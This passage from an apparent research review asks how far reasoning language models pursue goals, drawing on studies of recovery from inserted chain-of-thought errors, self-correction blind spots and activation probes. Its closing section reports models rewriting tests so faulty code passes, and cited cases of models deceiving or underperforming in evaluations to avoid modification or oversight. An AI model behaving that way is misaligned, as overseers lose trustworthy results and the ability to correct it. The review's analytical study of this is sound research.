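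The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score captures something stable about each model. It is less clear that the score measures how strongly a model pursues a goal. Everitt and colleagues note that they measure only the goal given in the prompt, and that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short or finish promptly. A model that strongly pursued short outputs would appear to pursue the prompt's goal involving blocks only weakly.

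They also told Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, which lowered its performance. Encouraging it raised performance somewhat, though not to the level its abilities allowed. This is a small example of a model adjusting its effort to the stakes it is told about, but a model could also have learned this behavior from text in which people stop trying after hearing that their answer doesn't matter.

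The team left out models trained for long reasoning because these models often made up the environment's replies. The scores therefore can't show whether outcome training makes a model use more of its abilities. Experiments that insert mistakes into a chain of thought address that question more directly.

### Recovering from an inserted mistake

A model that writes to reach a right answer should notice when its reasoning goes wrong and repair it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems that all nine had solved, including 600 in maths. They cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points and changed it, for example by adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then wrote eight separate continuations from that point.

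In most cases, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight continuations. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the weakest. The two strongest models stayed above 99 per cent after up to five wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between those steps.

Expressions of doubt seem to play a part in this. In undisturbed reasoning, the models questioned what came before in about 15 per cent of sentences. The share jumped after an intervention and returned to normal within about five sentences. But the models also expressed doubt about steps that were merely unfamiliar. When the team inserted a correct step written by another model, one model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on.

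Accuracy fell more consistently when another model paraphrased the reasoning so far than under any other change, including errors, although it remained fairly high. The paraphrase kept the content but removed most of the hedging, and only 7.6 per cent of the sentences that followed expressed doubt. If a model checked its work whenever checking would help, a more confident tone earlier in the text shouldn't matter. This looks more like a model continuing in the style of the preceding text.

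The extra effort wasn't well matched to the problem either. For the 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, a wrong step lengthened the reasoning by about 10 per cent, while an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph, which needs no checking, lengthened it by 54 per cent.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) got much worse results from models of the same family. They placed the unhelpful text at the start of the reasoning. Some of it solved an unrelated question, and some solved the right question incorrectly. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92 per cent of its original value. When asked directly, the larger models identified irrelevant passages almost perfectly, yet they were more easily misled than the smaller models by short irrelevant passages.

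Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed on such passages. In 28, the model continued with the wrong topic. In 29, it had at least one "aha moment", but used it to check a detail of the wrong problem. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution raised accuracy by at least 15 points, but to no more than about half its normal level.

The two studies' results probably differ so much because of the text surrounding the inserted passage. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, the context usually still included at least the first tenth of the model's original chain, which was about the right problem. In the other experiment, only the user's question indicated the right problem. The models seem to take their goal largely from their recent reasoning, much as gpt-oss-20b followed transplanted reasoning about a different grid.

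### Catching its own mistakes

Models may catch inserted errors more easily than errors they make themselves. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on worked solutions to multiplication and Sudoku problems. A fifth of the solutions contained inserted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and a correction. On Sudoku, the trained Qwen model recognised 94 per cent of new inserted errors but only 8 per cent of errors made by a copy of the same model trained on solutions without inserted errors.

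The inserted errors were realistic. For multiplication, the program that generated them could reproduce at least 95 per cent of the errors the models actually made. Wu and colleagues think context explains the difference, because a model makes particular errors in particular places. They argue that this helps explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs works so well for self-correction. This is plausible, but both models they compared were trained with supervised learning.

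*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), a later pilot, found a similar gap between learning a correction and using it. Models became better at predicting verified corrections to wrong solutions, but no version consistently solved more problems than a model given standard training. The pilot was small, and the models already solved about nine in ten problems before this training.

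Ordinary chat models could correct many of the errors they leave in their own output. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own output. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which the success rate drops when the error is in the model's own output. A model that corrected 80 per cent of errors in the user's message and 28 per cent of those in its own output would have a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average over 14 models was 64.5 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent.

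Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In common datasets for chat models, the typical response contains no words such as "wait" or "however", while responses written by reasoning models contain dozens. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction removed about three quarters of the blind spot. This fits Wu and colleagues' result, since the errors in Tsui's main test were also inserted. When errors that the models had made and missed were presented as the user's, the models corrected them only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of the time.

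*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that, on the MATH-500 benchmark, reasoning models reached the right answer after 40.8 per cent of the failures detected in their own work, compared with 17.8 per cent for ordinary instruction-following models. On a logic test called LogiQA2, the ordinary models recovered more often.

It is unclear how much of this adaptation comes from outcome training. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that two large chat models recovered from inserted errors on MATH-500 about as well as an early version of the reasoning model QwQ, although only R1 avoided a meaningful loss of accuracy. The distilled models in von Recum and colleagues' experiment learned to reason by imitating R1, and the larger ones recovered almost perfectly. A model can therefore adapt in this way without having learned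 to do so from the results of its own attempts.

One comparison suggests a difference. Von Recum and colleagues also gave models flawed reasoning on five tasks and asked them to find the first mistake. QwQ-32B, which Qwen trained with outcome rewards, and the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation are both based on Qwen models of the same size. The last two columns show the reasoning and ordinary versions of another Qwen model. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

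| Task | QwQ-32B | R1 distilled, 32B | Qwen3-30B, thinking | Qwen3-30B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching brackets | 66.7 | 42.4 | 38.1 | 15.2 |
| Logical deduction | 66.9 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 90.3 | 89.4 | 76.4 | 76.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 94.6 | 86.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 |
| Sorting words | 53.2 | 30.7 | 50.8 | 2.8 |

The outcome-trained model outperforms the distilled one on every task, and by a wide margin on three. But the two models differed in training data as well as training method. Yang and colleagues' results also show that finding a mistake on request is only part of recovering from one.

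### Estimates of success inside the network

A model could decide when to go back or stop by using an internal estimate of whether it is on track, and something like this estimate exists. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether its solution to a maths problem was wrong. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe rated a random wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a random right one 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. From the first step alone, the figure was 79 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a classifier given only the text.

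The probe may partly be detecting hard problems. To check, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions scored higher for most models, but only barely for the 14-billion-parameter model. Yuan and colleagues describe their one reasoning model as trained by reinforcement learning, but it is a 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1. For that model, right solutions scored slightly higher, and the comparison covered just 14 problems. So there is little evidence that the probe could distinguish that model's right solutions from its wrong ones.

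Attempts to use the signal mostly failed. When the probe chose among 12 solutions from the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 62 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a majority vote and 88 per cent for a perfect choice. Removing the "error" direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most 4 points. Blending in activations from a correct solution could reduce accuracy to zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic, not causal.

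That conclusion goes too far, because blending activations from two different texts could wreck a network's output whatever role the signal normally plays. The experiments show only that these ways of using the signal from outside don't work, so the model may still use it internally. They also involved only two small models without reasoning training.

For reasoning models, researchers have mainly used such signals to end the reasoning from outside the model. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe estimates how likely each intermediate answer is to be correct, and a program ends the reasoning once that estimate is high enough. Boppana and colleagues saved tokens in a similar way. *SpecExit* (2025) predicts from activations how far the reasoning has progressed. *Prune to Probe* (2026) briefly perturbs activations related to continuing and checks whether the model's decision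 is stable. The paper warns that a stable decision is not guaranteed to be correct.

These programs would save few tokens if a model already stopped as soon as its own estimate was high. But long reasoning is weak evidence that the model lacks a goal, since models usually aren't penalized for extra tokens.

None of these experiments changes the estimate inside a reasoning model to test whether the model then continues, backtracks or stops. The closest evidence is a loose correlation between R1's reconsiderations and shifts in Boppana and colleagues' probe. The experiments also don't vary the number of tokens a model is told it may use. If a model managed its effort towards an answer, a smaller budget should make it drop repeated checks before it drops the calculation itself.

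### How far the goal seems to reach

Developers have found reasoning models that pursue the score instead of the task, for example by changing the tests that check their code so that faulty code passes. This suggests that whatever guides the model can be closer to the reward than to the user's request. It is little evidence of whether the goal extends beyond the current answer, because tampering with the tests would serve the goal of a high score as well as it would serve a longer-term goal.

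A model that gives up some of its score now for something later would be better evidence that its goal extends past the answer. Arghal and colleagues cite work in which models behaved deceptively or underperformed during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. If that explanation is right, those models did have such goals. But Arghal and colleagues describe the current evidence for deliberate scheming as limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls. Neither their own experiment nor the work of Everitt and colleagues can provide this evidence, because the goal in the first was a square on the grid and the second measured only the goal in the prompt.

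Firmer evidence suggests that a model may lose its goal before it reaches the answer. The models that Yang and colleagues studied often lost track of the user's question within a single response, after a passage about something else, so they seem unlikely to have goals that persist across conversations. However, they were open models from early 2025, and developers have since trained models on much longer tasks, where a model that lost track of the goal would not earn the reward.
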